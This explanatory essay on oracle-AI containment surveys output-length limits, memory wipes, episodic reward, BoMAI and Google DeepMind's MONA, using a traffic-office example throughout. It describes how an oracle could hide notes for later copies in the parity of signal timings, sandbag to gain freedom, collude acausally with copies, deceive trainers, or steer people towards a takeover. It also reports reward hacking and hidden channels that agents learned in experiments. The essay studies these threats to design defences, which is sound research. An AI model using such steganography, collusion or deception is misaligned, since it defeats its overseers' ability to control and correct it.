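The designers can only do this if they can verify the first part without knowing the rest. Suppose one of the city's 1,024 junctions has a faulty signal controller, and the junctions are split equally among 32 districts. The office can ask which district contains the fault, test that district's circuit, reward the oracle, and then ask which junction it is. The street closures are harder to split up. Closing a northern street may be a good idea only if a particular southern street stays open, so nobody can tell whether the northern half of the plan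 is right until they know the southern half. Armstrong and O'Rourke accept this restriction and recommend questions that break down into small parts people can verify independently.

The readers still receive the full 10 bits, but verification removes most of the oracle's choice about which 10 bits to send, because only the correct ones earn a reward. Gurkenglas, a participant in the discussion under *Contest*, suggested measuring this choice directly. A proof thousands of lines long may leave an oracle almost no choice if very few proofs would pass the check.

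In Gurkenglas's scheme, the designers first define a default way to pick randomly among valid answers. The oracle must then prove to a simple checking program that its own method makes no answer more than c times as likely as the default does. With 1,024 equally likely valid answers and c = 4, the oracle must spread its choice over at least 256 of them. It can therefore have 2 bits of influence over which answer people see, plus one more by deciding whether to answer. The scheme assumes that a random pick from any quarter of the valid answers would be safe.

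Each doubling of c makes the oracle's task easier and gives it one more bit. Gurkenglas warned against starting with a low c and raising it until the oracle succeeds. If the oracle can cooperate with itself across episodes, it could fail on purpose until the designers gave it enough freedom.

### Whether short answers are safe

A limit on length can block harmful messages that need many bits, but a single bit can do a lot of damage if people have decided in advance to act on it. If a transport office asks an oracle whether to hand the traffic lights to a control system that another AI designed, one "yes" is enough to put that system in charge, because the question already contains all the details.

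The list offers a more dependable guarantee. If people do nothing except carry out the chosen option, one answer cannot do more harm than the worst option on the list. This holds regardless of the oracle's intelligence or the number of bits, provided somebody has judged every option correctly.

Armstrong and O'Rourke leave that job to the oracle's users. Their 5-bit limit is only an illustration, and they give no method for calculating K. Certifying a list is easier than answering the question, since engineers may know that none of four signal plans would be a disaster without knowing which would work best. But people tend to consult an oracle when they cannot foresee the consequences, which also makes a disaster harder to rule out. Users also have to decide who should be safe. Mattsson and colleagues describe advice that gives an apparent defender enough information to sabotage an attacker,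 which makes it unclear whose side the AI should take.

If every option is harmful, the best the oracle can do is name the least harmful one. Armstrong and O'Rourke's definition of a top-answer-preserving reward includes a blank answer on the list, which the oracle could use to decline. However, if a blank answer gets no reward and a bad plan still gets some for being the best available, a reward-maximizing oracle will always name a plan. The users would have to reward the blank answer when it was the right one, which would require finding out that all the plans were bad.

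An oracle can also do harm by steering people away from the one option that would have prevented it. In one entry in *Contest*, the oracle picks the best course of action from a list that people have written, and judges score the consequences later. The participant cousin_it pointed out that if a hostile AI were about to emerge and one of the listed actions would stop it, the oracle could recommend a different action so that the hostile AI would take over and give the oracle the maximum reward. This could happen even if people had checked every action on the list and found none of them dangerous.

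An episodic oracle ignores rewards that come after the episode ends, so it gains from a takeover only if the takeover happens before then. Short episodes therefore reduce the risk, but the questions people most want to ask tend to need long episodes, because judges need time to see the consequences of a course of action.

The questions leak information to this oracle too. If the office asks which district contains the faulty controller, gets the answer "district 7", and then asks which junction in district 7 it should repair, the oracle learns that people believed its answer and probably that their test confirmed it. A 500-character follow-up question can give the oracle up to 4,000 bits, compared with the 5 bits in its answer.

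The office could prevent the leak by fixing all its questions in advance. To find one junction among 1,024, it could number them in binary and ask for each of the ten digits. None of these questions depends on an earlier answer, so none reveals what happened to that answer. But an engineer who can test a district's circuit has no similar way to test whether the third digit of the faulty junction's number is a 1. The office would therefore lose most of its ability to verify each answer before asking for the next. In this case, it is difficult to deprive the oracle of feedback and also keep the partial verification that removes its incentive to combine answers.

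### What people would ask

The limits also make an oracle less useful. Stuart Armstrong tried to find out how much less by opening a public contest on 31 July 2019 for questions that would be both safe and useful. He offered $350 for the best question to a low-bandwidth oracle, $350 for the best question to a counterfactual oracle, and $300 for interesting ideas that didn't quite work. In *Contest* he acknowledged that users of either design cannot ask whatever they like or hold long discussions to clarify their terms.

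After seeing some of the entries, he added that each one must state how long the episode lasts and how to calculate the outcome by the time it ends. This rules out some questions even when the possible answers fit on a short list. For example, one participant wanted to ask for the most likely explanation of why people have never detected alien civilizations, but nobody would know by the deadline whether the oracle had picked the right explanation.

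Sometimes people can get round the problem by comparing the oracle's choice with a random one. In Armstrong's example, a funder has to choose among a million AI safety projects. The oracle names one team, the funder picks another at random, and both receive money for a year. The oracle earns its reward if the funder then judges that its team did better. A project better than 90 per cent of the others wins this comparison about 90 per cent of the time, so the oracle maximizes its expected reward by naming the best project, even though nobody ranks all million.

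In *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* (2020), Armstrong split the low-bandwidth prize between Wei Dai and William_S. Dai proposed asking the oracle where to find evidence of the most serious crime that somebody was committing or planning. The oracle would choose a location and where to search there, such as a basement or a browser history. The police would search it and investigate further if they found enough evidence, and the oracle's reward would depend on how serious the crime turned out to be. Dai described this as a way to run a "minimally intrusive police state".

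William_S proposed asking the oracle to criticize a plan for building an aligned AI. People would first list possible objections and open questions. The oracle would pick one, and people would spend equal time thinking about its choice and another item chosen at random. It would earn a reward if they found its choice more useful to think about. The oracle could only choose from what people had already listed, but it could help them see which items deserved more attention.

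The low-bandwidth entries vary enormously in how much the oracle can output. *Contest* gives the sizes of the first two lists below. The other sizes are assumptions for comparison.

| Question | List of possible answers | Bits per answer | What determines the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which company's shares will rise most? | 1,000 companies | About 10 | The company's final rank |
| Which project should we fund? | 1 million projects | About 20 | A comparison with a random project |
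| Where is the most serious bug in this software? | 1 million lines of code, 16 types of bug | About 24 | The seriousness of the bug that experts find there |
| Where is there evidence of the most serious crime? | Every 10-metre square of land on Earth, 32 places to look in each | About 45 | The seriousness of the crime |
| Which neighbourhoods should we evacuate before a natural disaster? | Any combination of 1,000 neighbourhoods | 1,000 | The costs and benefits of the evacuation |

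All of these exceed the 5-bit limit in Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, the evacuation question by a factor of 200. It has more possible answers than a year of daily yes-or-no questions combined. The entries count as low-bandwidth because the oracle must choose from a set of answers fixed in advance, but nobody could check every combination of neighbourhoods. People would have to rely on a general argument that evacuations are rarely catastrophic.

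Scoring by human judgement creates another problem, because the judges usually know which option the oracle chose. One participant, who wanted the oracle to pick the most important paragraph in a set of alignment proposals, conceded that it would maximize apparent insight, which may differ from real insight. Another designed a way to blind the judges. The oracle ranks a million possible experiments, and a computer program picks three at random. People run these three without seeing the ranking, and independent experts then rank them by how much they revealed. The oracle scores only if its order for the three matches the experts' order, which would happen one time in six by chance.

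The program then shows people which of the three experiments the oracle ranked highest and lowest, along with its overall top ten in random order, and deletes everything else. The output is still about 180 bits, almost all of them from the choice of the top ten. The design prevents the oracle from influencing the judges during the experiments, but does little to keep its final message short.

Enforcing the 5-bit limit would make most of these questions far less useful. The bug finder could only point to one of 32 blocks of code, each more than 31,000 lines long. The crime oracle would have to divide the Earth's land into 32 regions, each larger than the European Union. A series of 5-bit questions would restore the precision, but the police cannot confirm that a region contains the most serious crime without searching all of it. Similarly, experts cannot confirm that a block contains the worst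 bug without examining the other blocks.

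## Memory wiped between episodes

Many short answers can add up to a long message or plan, so designers often combine limits on output with a memory wipe. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a strict version, an oracle that can only answer yes or no and is reset by its operators after every answer. Häggström (2018), in *Strategies for an unfriendly oracle AI with reset button*, asks whether such a system could still smuggle out a dangerous message. He concludes that it may be possible in principle. Whether it would work in practice is unclear and depends on how well the AI can hide that some of its answers are dishonest.

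*Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) credits Armstrong, Bostrom and Sandberg with the view that resetting an oracle after each question would prevent it from manipulating its users over the long term. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* claims only that resetting prevents certain types of long-term plan. This weaker claim is easier to defend, because an ordinary reset clears only one of the places where information about earlier episodes can persist.

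### Where information persists

A memory wipe is complete if earlier episodes make no difference to how the system answers a given question:

P(A | Q, H) = P(A | Q)

Here A is the answer, Q is everything the operators give the system in the current episode, and H is the history of earlier episodes. Operators could test this by putting the same question to copies with different histories and comparing the answers. Even after a complete wipe, the questions can still reveal what earlier advice did.

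| Place | What it can hold | Does an ordinary reset clear it? |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The conversation so far and the system's working | Yes |
| Stored notes | Saved facts about users, the system's own summaries | Only if the operators delete them too |
| Weights | Anything the system has learned in training | No |
| Shared files | Logs, caches, databases, program code | No |
| Other running copies | Whatever is in their own contexts | No |
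| The outside world | Signal settings, published answers, people's memories | No |

*An AI-in-a-box success model* recommends a more thorough reset, in which the operators often start a new instance from the trained model on new hardware. This also discards any changes to the weights since training and anything left on the old machine. The AI loses what it had learned about the questioner, so it can no longer tailor its arguments to them. It is unclear whether the reset would also make it harder to write a message that persuades people in general. Such messages are likely to be longer, which is a reason to combine memory wipes with a length limit.

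Many commercial assistants and agents of 2025 and 2026 instead carry information from one session to the next, usually as text stored outside the model. The software saves facts about the user or searches old conversations, then inserts what it finds into the new context. Coding agents write notes and task lists to files and read them when they next start. When a long job fills the context, an agent may summarize its work and continue from the summary. The weights normally stay fixed, so deleting the stored text would remove most of this memory, provided the operators know where all the text is. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* mentions persistent memory, shared context and online learning (in which the weights keep changing during use) when discussing how an ambitious goal could spread, so that it might need to arise only once.

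Operators can also be wrong about what their systems share. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published by the AI evaluation organization METR, found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The incident shows that isolation can fail on a large scale, but it is much weaker evidence about wiped memory, because the agents could write to one another and did not have to coordinate without messages.

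### What a wipe takes away

A system without memory can still correct a deviation it observes. Touchette and Lloyd's controller for the logistic map calculated each correction from the deviation it had just measured, so it didn't need to store earlier ones. A freshly wiped traffic oracle can do the same every Monday if the office includes the latest figures with its question.

Memory matters more when each observation contains little information. In the earlier system, errors grow by half at each step, disturbances reach up to 1 unit, and the sensor reports only "left" or "right". A controller with memory could bring an error of 20 units down towards 4. Without memory, it can't tell whether "right" means 20 units away or 2, so it has to make a correction of the same size every time. A fixed correction of 3 units keeps the error within 4 units if it starts there. But an error of 20 units grows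 to 30, the correction reduces it only to 27, and the error keeps growing with each step.

Wiping memory therefore interferes more with recovering from large errors than with routine steering. It also interferes with learning from experience. The traffic oracle, for example, cannot determine which of its last nine recommendations worked unless the office tells it what they were and what happened next.

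Wiping the oracle's memory also makes it harder to spell out a message over many answers, because the oracle can't tell how many answers it has already given and therefore which digit comes next. It might still work this out from a date in the question. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* suggests a further precaution that bears on Häggström's question about hidden lies. People would ask only questions that they could eventually solve themselves, and would check a random selection of the answers, chosen after the oracle has given them. If one answer in 20 is a lie, checking 60 answers gives about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one lie. Wiping the oracle's memory helps because it stops the oracle from learning from experience which kinds of question people tend to check.

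### Forgetting and indifference

An AI that forgets earlier episodes can still have goals that extend to later ones. Similarly, a man who loses his memories every night might still wake up every morning wanting to stop the council from building a road through a nearby wood. He could keep a notebook by his bed, read each morning which councillors he has already spoken to, and add the day's results each evening to read the next morning.

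Suppose someone takes the notebook away. He now wastes time calling councillors he has already called, but he still wants to stop the road. He can also still do things today that will help tomorrow even if he forgets them, such as signing a petition or paying a surveyor to look for rare plants in the wood.

A temporary worker at the council might have a perfect memory, get paid at the end of each day and not care what happens after that. If he found a notebook full of useful advice, he would read it, as the amnesiac would, because it would help him with today's work. But unlike the amnesiac, he would have no reason to write anything in it for tomorrow.

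A wiped oracle with a lasting goal might, like the amnesiac, leave notes for itself, and it could hide them in its ordinary outputs. Suppose the office lets its oracle set the length of the green phases at 20 junctions to the nearest second. Choosing an odd or even number of seconds at each junction hardly affects the traffic, but it stores 20 bits. The following Monday, the office has to give the oracle the current settings, which contain the note. The new instance has the same weights, so it might find the note by considering where it would have hidden one. The engineers could destroy this note by rounding every phase to the nearest 10 seconds, but only if they had anticipated this hiding place.

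Some plans do not need notes, because their progress is visible in the city's traffic. If each Monday's recommendation moves 2 per cent of the drivers still on other routes into a single corridor, about 65 per cent will have moved after a year. Each instance only has to look at the current traffic and recommend another small shift in the same direction.

An instance may also be able to reconstruct what it has forgotten. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, distinguish between an oracle that tries to give the best forecast at the time and one that tries to have been right in hindsight. The second kind will try to make its forecast come true if it can influence the outcome afterward. Suppose the office asks on Monday how congested the city will be on Friday, wipes the oracle's memory, and asks on Wednesday for a signal plan. The oracle no longer has its forecast, but if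 it can see Monday's data, it can work out what it would have predicted and recommend the plan that makes that prediction correct.

Wiping memory makes an oracle less able to pursue a lasting goal but doesn't remove its incentive to do so. Episodic reward is meant to remove that incentive. If it worked, the oracle could keep its memories and have no reason to use them against later users.

### Coordination without messages

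Copies of a system may be able to coordinate even if they can't leave one another notes. The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The LessWrong entry *Acausal trade* explains that a player who follows causal decision theory, which considers only what an action causes, will defect because its choice cannot affect the other player's.

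Some decision theorists argue that a player should nevertheless cooperate with a sufficiently similar opponent, because each one's choice is evidence about the other's. Oesterheld notes that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter calls this idea superrationality. Similar oracles might collude for the same reason, and two instances of a wiped oracle are about as similar as opponents can be.

*Open Problems with Myopia* turns this into a game played across episodes. The agent can press a button or leave it alone. Pressing earns 1 point in the current episode but costs 10 points in the next one. The agent is myopic, meaning that it values only the current episode, so one would expect it to press. Its score also depends on what the agent in the previous episode did:

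| | The previous agent left the button alone | The previous agent pressed |
|---|---|---|
| This agent presses | +1 | −9 |
| This agent leaves it alone | 0 | −10 |

In both columns, pressing scores one point more than not pressing. A causal reasoner therefore presses, as does every other copy, and all but the first end up with −9. An agent that expects all copies to choose alike compares −9 with 0 and doesn't press, because not pressing is evidence that its predecessor didn't press either. It still places no value on the next episode.

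This works even if the copies are not perfectly alike. If the agent believes that its predecessor made the same choice with probability p, pressing the button is worth 1 − 10p on average and leaving it alone is worth −10(1 − p). Leaving it alone is better when p exceeds 0.55, which is only slightly more than an even chance.

*Open Problems with Myopia* uses leaving the button alone to represent deception, because both give up some reward now for more later. A deceptive system might do what its trainers want so that they don't change it, or so that they deploy it. Designers who rely on myopia therefore need agents that reliably press the button.

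A memory wipe can make this kind of coordination easier. If each copy knew its episode number, the first would know that it had no predecessor, so it could press without losing anything. The second could work this out and would have no reason to hold back either, and so on for each later copy. A copy that doesn't know its episode number can't start this chain, because as far as it can tell, it almost certainly has a predecessor.

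Rubi and Johannes describe the same problem for predictions. They call an oracle acausal if it takes into account what its choice implies about its copies and other similar systems. Even though such an oracle values only its score on the present question, it might give a slightly worse prediction as part of a pattern in which all its copies help one another. They consider this especially likely if the oracle expects further questions before the answer to the first is known. For example, the traffic office might ask in January about delays in June, then ask for advice every week in between.

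The same similarity weakens the safeguard of using several oracles. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* suggests putting one question to several oracles that cannot communicate. A lie then works only if they all choose the same one, which is unlikely if their designs and motivations differ. Asking one oracle several times, with its memory wiped in between, is a much weaker test because an instance that finds a convincing lie can expect the others to find it too.

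### Not knowing which episode it is

Losing count can change a decision even for a causal reasoner that values only the present. In another version of the button game in *Open Problems with Myopia*, pressing still earns 1 point now, but the 10-point penalty falls on every timestep after the 1,000th. If the agent is already past that point, it pays the penalty itself. If q is the probability that it is past that point, pressing is worth

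1 − 10q

The agent presses if q is below 10 per cent and leaves the button alone if q is above 10 per cent.

An agent that knows it is at timestep 5 presses, because the penalty can only fall on others. Suppose the operators wipe its memory, so that it thinks it is equally likely to be at any timestep. If it expects 1,100 timesteps in total, the probability q that it is past the 1,000th is about 9 per cent, and pressing is worth about +0.09. If it expects 1,200, q is about 17 per cent and pressing is worth about −0.67. With 2,000, pressing is worth −4. If it expects more than about 1,111 timesteps, the agent at timestep 5 protects the later ones by not pressing, because it might be at one of them.

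A second example in *Open Problems with Myopia* uses the prisoner's dilemma. Alice and Bob each receive 1 if both cooperate and −1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 2 and the other −1. But there is a 50 per cent chance that the game swaps their actions, so that Alice's choice counts as Bob's and Bob's as hers. If only one defects, each now receives 0.5 on average. Alice therefore does better by cooperating whatever Bob does, even if she cares only about her own payoff. With these payoffs, any chance of a swap above one in three has the same effect. *Open Problems with Myopia* compares this to the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which selfish people choose fair rules because they do not know whose place they will occupy.

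An agent might be unsure whether its episode is real. Suppose it has two buttons. The first ends the game and gives it 1 point, while the second takes 1 point from it and gives the previous agent 10. The first seems the obvious choice unless the previous agent might be simulating the present one to decide whether to let it exist. If the present agent might be that simulation, it may press the second button. A newly deployed system could similarly defer to the aims of an earlier version of itself. The earlier agent may not even need to run a simulation, because it could predict its successor's choice by reasoning about it.

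The more practical concern is a system that cannot tell whether it is in training or in use. If deceiving its trainers has little downside for the system and it would gain a lot from successful deployment, even a small chance that it is in a position to benefit can make deception the better choice.

Operators could try to remove the agent's uncertainty about which episode it is in by writing the episode number at the top of every question. If the agent believed the number, it would no longer have a reason to weigh other episodes in the 1,000-timestep game. But an oracle with a lasting goal could also use the number to work out which digit of a long message to send next. Hiding the number protects against messages sent in instalments, but it encourages the agent to act for all the episodes it might be in.

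### Whether real systems would reason this way

All of this requires a system that reasons about its copies or its own position. One reader of *Open Problems with Myopia* thought that current training pushes reward-seeking systems the other way, because policy-gradient reinforcement learning strengthens individual actions that earned more reward, and so favours defection against copies if the training includes suitable games. The reader expected collusion to be more likely where selection acts on whole policies, as in the population-based tests by Krueger and colleagues. The reader still worried about how systems would reason about simulations, and that long-term goals would prevail once a system reflects at length.

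Another reader questioned the button game itself. Reinforcement learning normally treats episodes as independent, so the reader found it very strange that an action could change the next episode's reward. The reply was that the game breaks this independence deliberately, to expose behaviour that would otherwise stay hidden. When an oracle advises a city, the episodes are already dependent, because each one begins with the roads as the earlier advice left them.

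Identical weights don't guarantee identical behaviour. Each copy receives a different question, and many systems choose partly at random among likely answers. If ten copies each independently do their part of a plan 90 per cent of the time, all ten do so only 35 per cent of the time. Plans that need every copy are therefore fragile, but a plan to shift traffic gradually into one corridor would still work if the copies failed to do their part in a few of the weeks.

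Rubi and Johannes hope that training will produce causal oracles by default. They acknowledge that the training data can't confirm this, because an intelligent acausal oracle would give the same answers in training and behave differently only when it stood to gain. A reader objected that oracles would obviously be myopic by default, so there was little point in comparing other kinds. Rubi and Johannes replied that myopia was probably the default, but that nothing in the training pushed towards it and nobody could yet guarantee it or test for it. Even guaranteed myopia would not solve the problem of acausal reasoning.

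*Open Problems with Myopia* considers deliberately building agents with a "dumb decision theory". These agents would always defect against their copies, break any deal with other episodes, and never doubt which episode they were in. They would also never modify themselves or build successors to reason differently. Causal decision theory meets several of these conditions but fails the last. Agents that cooperate with their copies get more reward in many situations, so a causal agent has a reason to become one. Restoring the original weights after every episode would undo any change the agent had made to itself, but would not affect a successor running elsewhere.

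In the discussion of this proposal, one participant pointed out that an agent could be certain who it is and also certain that it is in a simulation. The proposal would require a much more specific belief, roughly that humans built the agent and that no other intelligence arranged for those humans to exist. The participant doubted that anyone can yet shape an AI's beliefs so precisely, and expected this to be about as hard as aligning the AI.

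## Rewards that end with the episode

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) presents a complete design based on episodic reward, called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), with a safety theorem. BoMAI uses the full history of every episode to predict what its actions will lead to, but it chooses those actions only for the reward they bring in the current episode. The feedback loop stays in place, so safety depends on BoMAI having no incentive to use it to steer the outside world.

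### A room with one door

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step it displays a short text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and enters a reward between 0 and 1. No information can leave while the room's only door is shut. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the computer ends the episode and fills in a reward of 0 for every remaining step before the door opens. A time limit ends the episode if the operator never presses the button.

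Cohen and colleagues' argument for why this makes BoMAI harmless has four steps:

1. BoMAI chooses its actions only to maximize the reward for the current episode.
2. It cannot affect the outside world until the operator leaves, which ends the episode.
3. By then, the operator has already given all the rewards for that episode.
4. Affecting the outside world therefore cannot increase the reward that BoMAI is maximizing.

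The argument depends on the reward arriving before anyone acts on the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke's share-picking oracle also has an episodic reward, but its episode lasts until the end of the week, and people buy shares based on its answers before then. If one of its answers got it released on Wednesday, it could still collect a reward on Friday.

Suppose the transport office puts its traffic oracle in such a room. On Monday an operator asks for a signal plan, scores it 0.8 and takes it to the engineers. The following Monday the operator comes back and types in the week's traffic figures. The oracle now has data on what its first plan did and can use it to propose a better one, so it can steer the city's traffic from week to week. But each Monday's reward doesn't depend on what drivers do afterwards. A plan that slowly funnels them into one corridor earns no extra reward unless it happens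 to impress the operator.

This also restricts what the office can reward. The operator has to score the plan before anyone tries it, so the score can't depend on whether traffic improves. Cohen and colleagues concede that BoMAI has an incentive to give convincing answers, which are correct only to the extent that the operator can recognize a correct answer. BoMAI can still increase its reward by influencing the operator inside the room.

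The zero reward after the door opens can also distort BoMAI's answers. In the comments on Cohen's forum post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019), Wei Dai imagined asking BoMAI whether someone's symptoms need emergency treatment. BoMAI would say no whatever the symptoms, because if it said yes, the operator would rush out and it would get no reward for the rest of the episode.

### How BoMAI could be wrong about its reward

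BoMAI doesn't start out knowing how its room works. It has an enormous collection of world-models, which are programs that predict the next observation and reward from everything that has happened so far. Each has a prior probability, which BoMAI updates after every step. At the start of an episode it takes the most probable model and plans the actions that maximize

E[r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ]

where m is the number of steps in the episode, rⱼ is the reward at step j, and E is the expected value according to that model. The sum contains no reward from any later episode.

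In some episodes a human mentor chooses the actions instead, so BoMAI can learn from the results. The mentor is more likely to take over when BoMAI expects to learn a lot, and this probability falls towards zero over time. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, if its collection of models includes a true model of the world. That condition makes BoMAI impossible to run in practice, since it would have to simulate the entire world along with a vast number of alternatives.

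The four-step argument applies to the actual room, but BoMAI acts on its most probable model of the room. If that model is wrong, BoMAI may expect a benefit from outside influence where none exists. Cohen and colleagues worried, for example, about the memory cell where the computer stores the reward. In one model, the reward might be the number the operator types, and in another, the number the memory cell ends up holding. The two models make identical predictions as long as nobody tampers with the memory, so BoMAI can't use ordinary experience to distinguish them.

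The models imply different behaviour, however. Under the memory-cell model, BoMAI could gain by tricking the operator into starting some process outside the room that later changes the stored number to 1. Cohen and colleagues conclude more generally that an agent may try to influence the outside world even when a causal diagram correctly shows that it has nothing to gain from doing so, if it is using a different diagram.

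Since experience can't rule out the memory-cell model, they make it improbable from the start. A model of the room needs only limited memory, because the room can be in only so many states. The memory-cell model also has to work out what the operator does after leaving and how this affects the computer, all before it can predict the current reward. Cohen and colleagues therefore give each world-model a fixed number of memory cells, ℓ, for its calculations during an episode, and make its prior probability proportional to

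β^ℓ

where β is between 0 and 1. Between episodes a model can use unlimited memory, so it can still work out what happened in the world while the door was open. The prior favours models in which the outside world stands still during an episode.

For example, if β is 0.5 and the memory-cell model uses 20 extra cells, it starts out about a million times less probable than an otherwise similar model without them. If β is 0.1, it starts out 10²⁰ times less probable. Observations will not change either ratio as long as the two models make identical predictions.

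### What the theorem leaves open

The penalty helps only if harmful models need more memory. Cohen and colleagues define a model as benign if the rewards it predicts don't depend on outside events that BoMAI's actions caused during the same episode. Their Space Requirements Assumption is that any sufficiently accurate model that is not benign uses more memory during an episode than a true model does. Accuracy here refers only to predicting the results of what BoMAI does, because it never sees the results of plans it doesn't try.

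The safety theorem then follows:

lim P(from some episode i₀ onwards, BoMAI always uses a benign model) = 1 as β → 0

In the proof, BoMAI's chosen model eventually becomes accurate and, if β is small enough, probably needs no more memory than the true model. By the assumption, no harmful model can be that accurate with that little memory.

Cohen and colleagues looked for evidence in the leaderboard of OpenAI Gym, a collection of test environments for reinforcement learning. Among the agents that performed above the median, those for larger environments used more memory. This fits the idea that modeling a larger system takes more memory, but it is only weak evidence about the best possible program for predicting a room.

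The word "asymptotically" in the title matters because the theorem doesn't give a value for i₀, which could be the tenth episode or the ten-millionth. It also doesn't give the β needed for, say, 99 per cent confidence. Before i₀, BoMAI might act on a harmful model, and a single success could do serious damage. The proof also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer.

Cohen and colleagues also argue, in what they admit is hand-waving, that the early episodes would be safe. BoMAI should learn quickly that it gets no more reward once the door opens, especially if the mentor demonstrates this a few times. It would need far more experience to make detailed plans for a world it never observes directly. By the time it could make such plans, it should already have learned that they would earn no reward.

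Paul Christiano raised this gap with Cohen in 2019, in the comments on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*. BoMAI did not yet have the memory penalty, so Cohen used a safeguard involving amnesia against memory-cell models. Even without that safeguard, a model loses probability whenever it predicts an actual event less well than the true model does, so BoMAI could act on a false belief about its memory only a finite number of times before experience refuted it. Christiano concluded that the theorem probably didn't need the amnesia. He also concluded that the theorem was weaker than the intuition behind it, because a system that becomes safe after a finite number of dangerous attempts still counts as safe in the limit. Cohen replied that his proof establishes safety without requiring BoMAI to test a dangerous plan. The memory penalty made the amnesia unnecessary in 2020, but the later version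 still has only informal arguments about the time before i₀.

### Training a model to look one step ahead

The designers of BoMAI can write the end of the episode directly into its planning formula. Language models have no such formula, because their behaviour comes from training. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) therefore applies short-sightedness to the training process. Its method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, was developed at Google DeepMind.

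Ending rewards with the episode is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a system earns high reward through an undesired strategy that takes at least two steps. For example, a traffic oracle might first recommend moving the road sensors from the side streets to the ring road, and later recommend diverting the ring road's traffic onto the side streets. Moving the sensors alone doesn't reduce the measured delays, and sensors left on the side streets would detect the diverted traffic. After both steps, the measured delays fall, but drivers wait as long as before.

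Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages the first step because it credits each action with the rewards that follow. At step i it favours the action that maximizes the expected value of

rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …

where γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count. MONA instead maximizes

rᵢᴵ + rᵢᴬ

Here rᵢᴵ is the immediate reward for the action and rᵢᴬ is an overseer's approval, based on how useful the overseer expects the action to be later on, without seeing its results. The oracle can still learn to carry out long projects, such as closing a street this year to rebuild a junction next year, if the engineers can see why each step is useful. But if it moves the sensors, it gets no credit just because the measured delays later fall.

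In Theorem 3.1, Farquhar and colleagues prove how this changes the agent's incentives, using a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. An agent has a control incentive on a variable if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that variable, to a reward that counts in its objective. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action affects the current state, which affects the next state and so on, and all the later rewards count. The agent therefore has a control incentive on every state and reward from step i to the end. Under MONA, only the rewards for step i count, so the agent has a control incentive on the current state, the immediate reward and the approval, but on nothing later.

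The approval remains on that list, so the agent still has an incentive to make an action look better to the overseer than it is. MONA removes the incentive to set up a later deception, so the overseer has the easier task of judging one step at a time.

### Tests with language models and a small grid

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. Two of them used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model from 2024, and had two steps per episode. Both training methods received the same rewards, but they differed in whether the reward for the second step also affected what the model learned about the first step.

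In the coding test, the model read a programming problem, wrote ten tests for it, and then wrote a program. Another language model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The program's score depended on how many of the model's own tests it passed, with a small penalty for length, so the model could raise its score by writing easy tests. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent responded to a sorting problem by writing the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order. Its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. Over ten runs, MONA scored lower on the model's own tests but higher on separate, high-quality tests that the model never saw.

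The researchers had to tell the model that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions, because it was otherwise too good at the task for training to make a difference. They think this instruction subtly affected what the model explored.

The loan test checked whether a model would pass itself a hidden message. The model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application from the summary alone. A monitor penalized any reference to nationality. The researchers rigged the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's income and expenses predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

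The ordinary agent scored above 0.4, yet the monitor penalised it less than 0.002 out of 1. It had learned to convey nationality through tone. In one example, it described the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply, while the MONA agent's hardly changed. The MONA agent reached about the best score possible without using nationality. The results cover five runs of each method.

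One experiment suggests that the monitor did not teach the ordinary agent to hide its message. The researchers had mistakenly reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so it rewarded references to nationality, yet the agent still conveyed nationality through tone. They suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training. The reward for correct decisions was enough to produce a hidden channel between the two steps.

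The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a 4 × 4 grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. An agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step, with a limit of 50 steps. The episode ends when the camera detects a box going in, so the agent is supposed to deliver one box. It can earn more by blocking the camera's view with a box, then delivering both. If the intended solution took 10 steps and the trick took 25, the agent would earn 0.90 with the intended solution and 1.75 with the trick.

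A fully short-sighted agent didn't learn to block the camera, and blocking became more common as the researchers increased the number of steps over which the agent optimized. When blocking the camera took more boxes, agents could optimize over more steps without learning to do it. The researchers also started training with an agent that always blocked the camera, and MONA trained it to stop. This is useful evidence that MONA changes what training rewards, because the agent already knew the trick, so a failure to discover it can't explain why the agent stopped.

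A fourth environment produced no clear result. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of colluding, including hiding information in their opening bids, but eventually went back to competing, as they did under MONA. Farquhar and colleagues blame problems with the learning setup.

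### When approval depends on results

Short-sighted optimization doesn't help much if the approval is based on what happened. Farquhar and colleagues showed this with a variant of the loan test. A model that did not change during training read the agent's summary and made the loan decision, and the researchers used the reward for that decision as the approval for the summary.

The agent still optimized a single step and could no longer coordinate with its own later decisions, but it learned to encode the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary because this influenced the frozen model. The approval score had reintroduced multi-step reward hacking.

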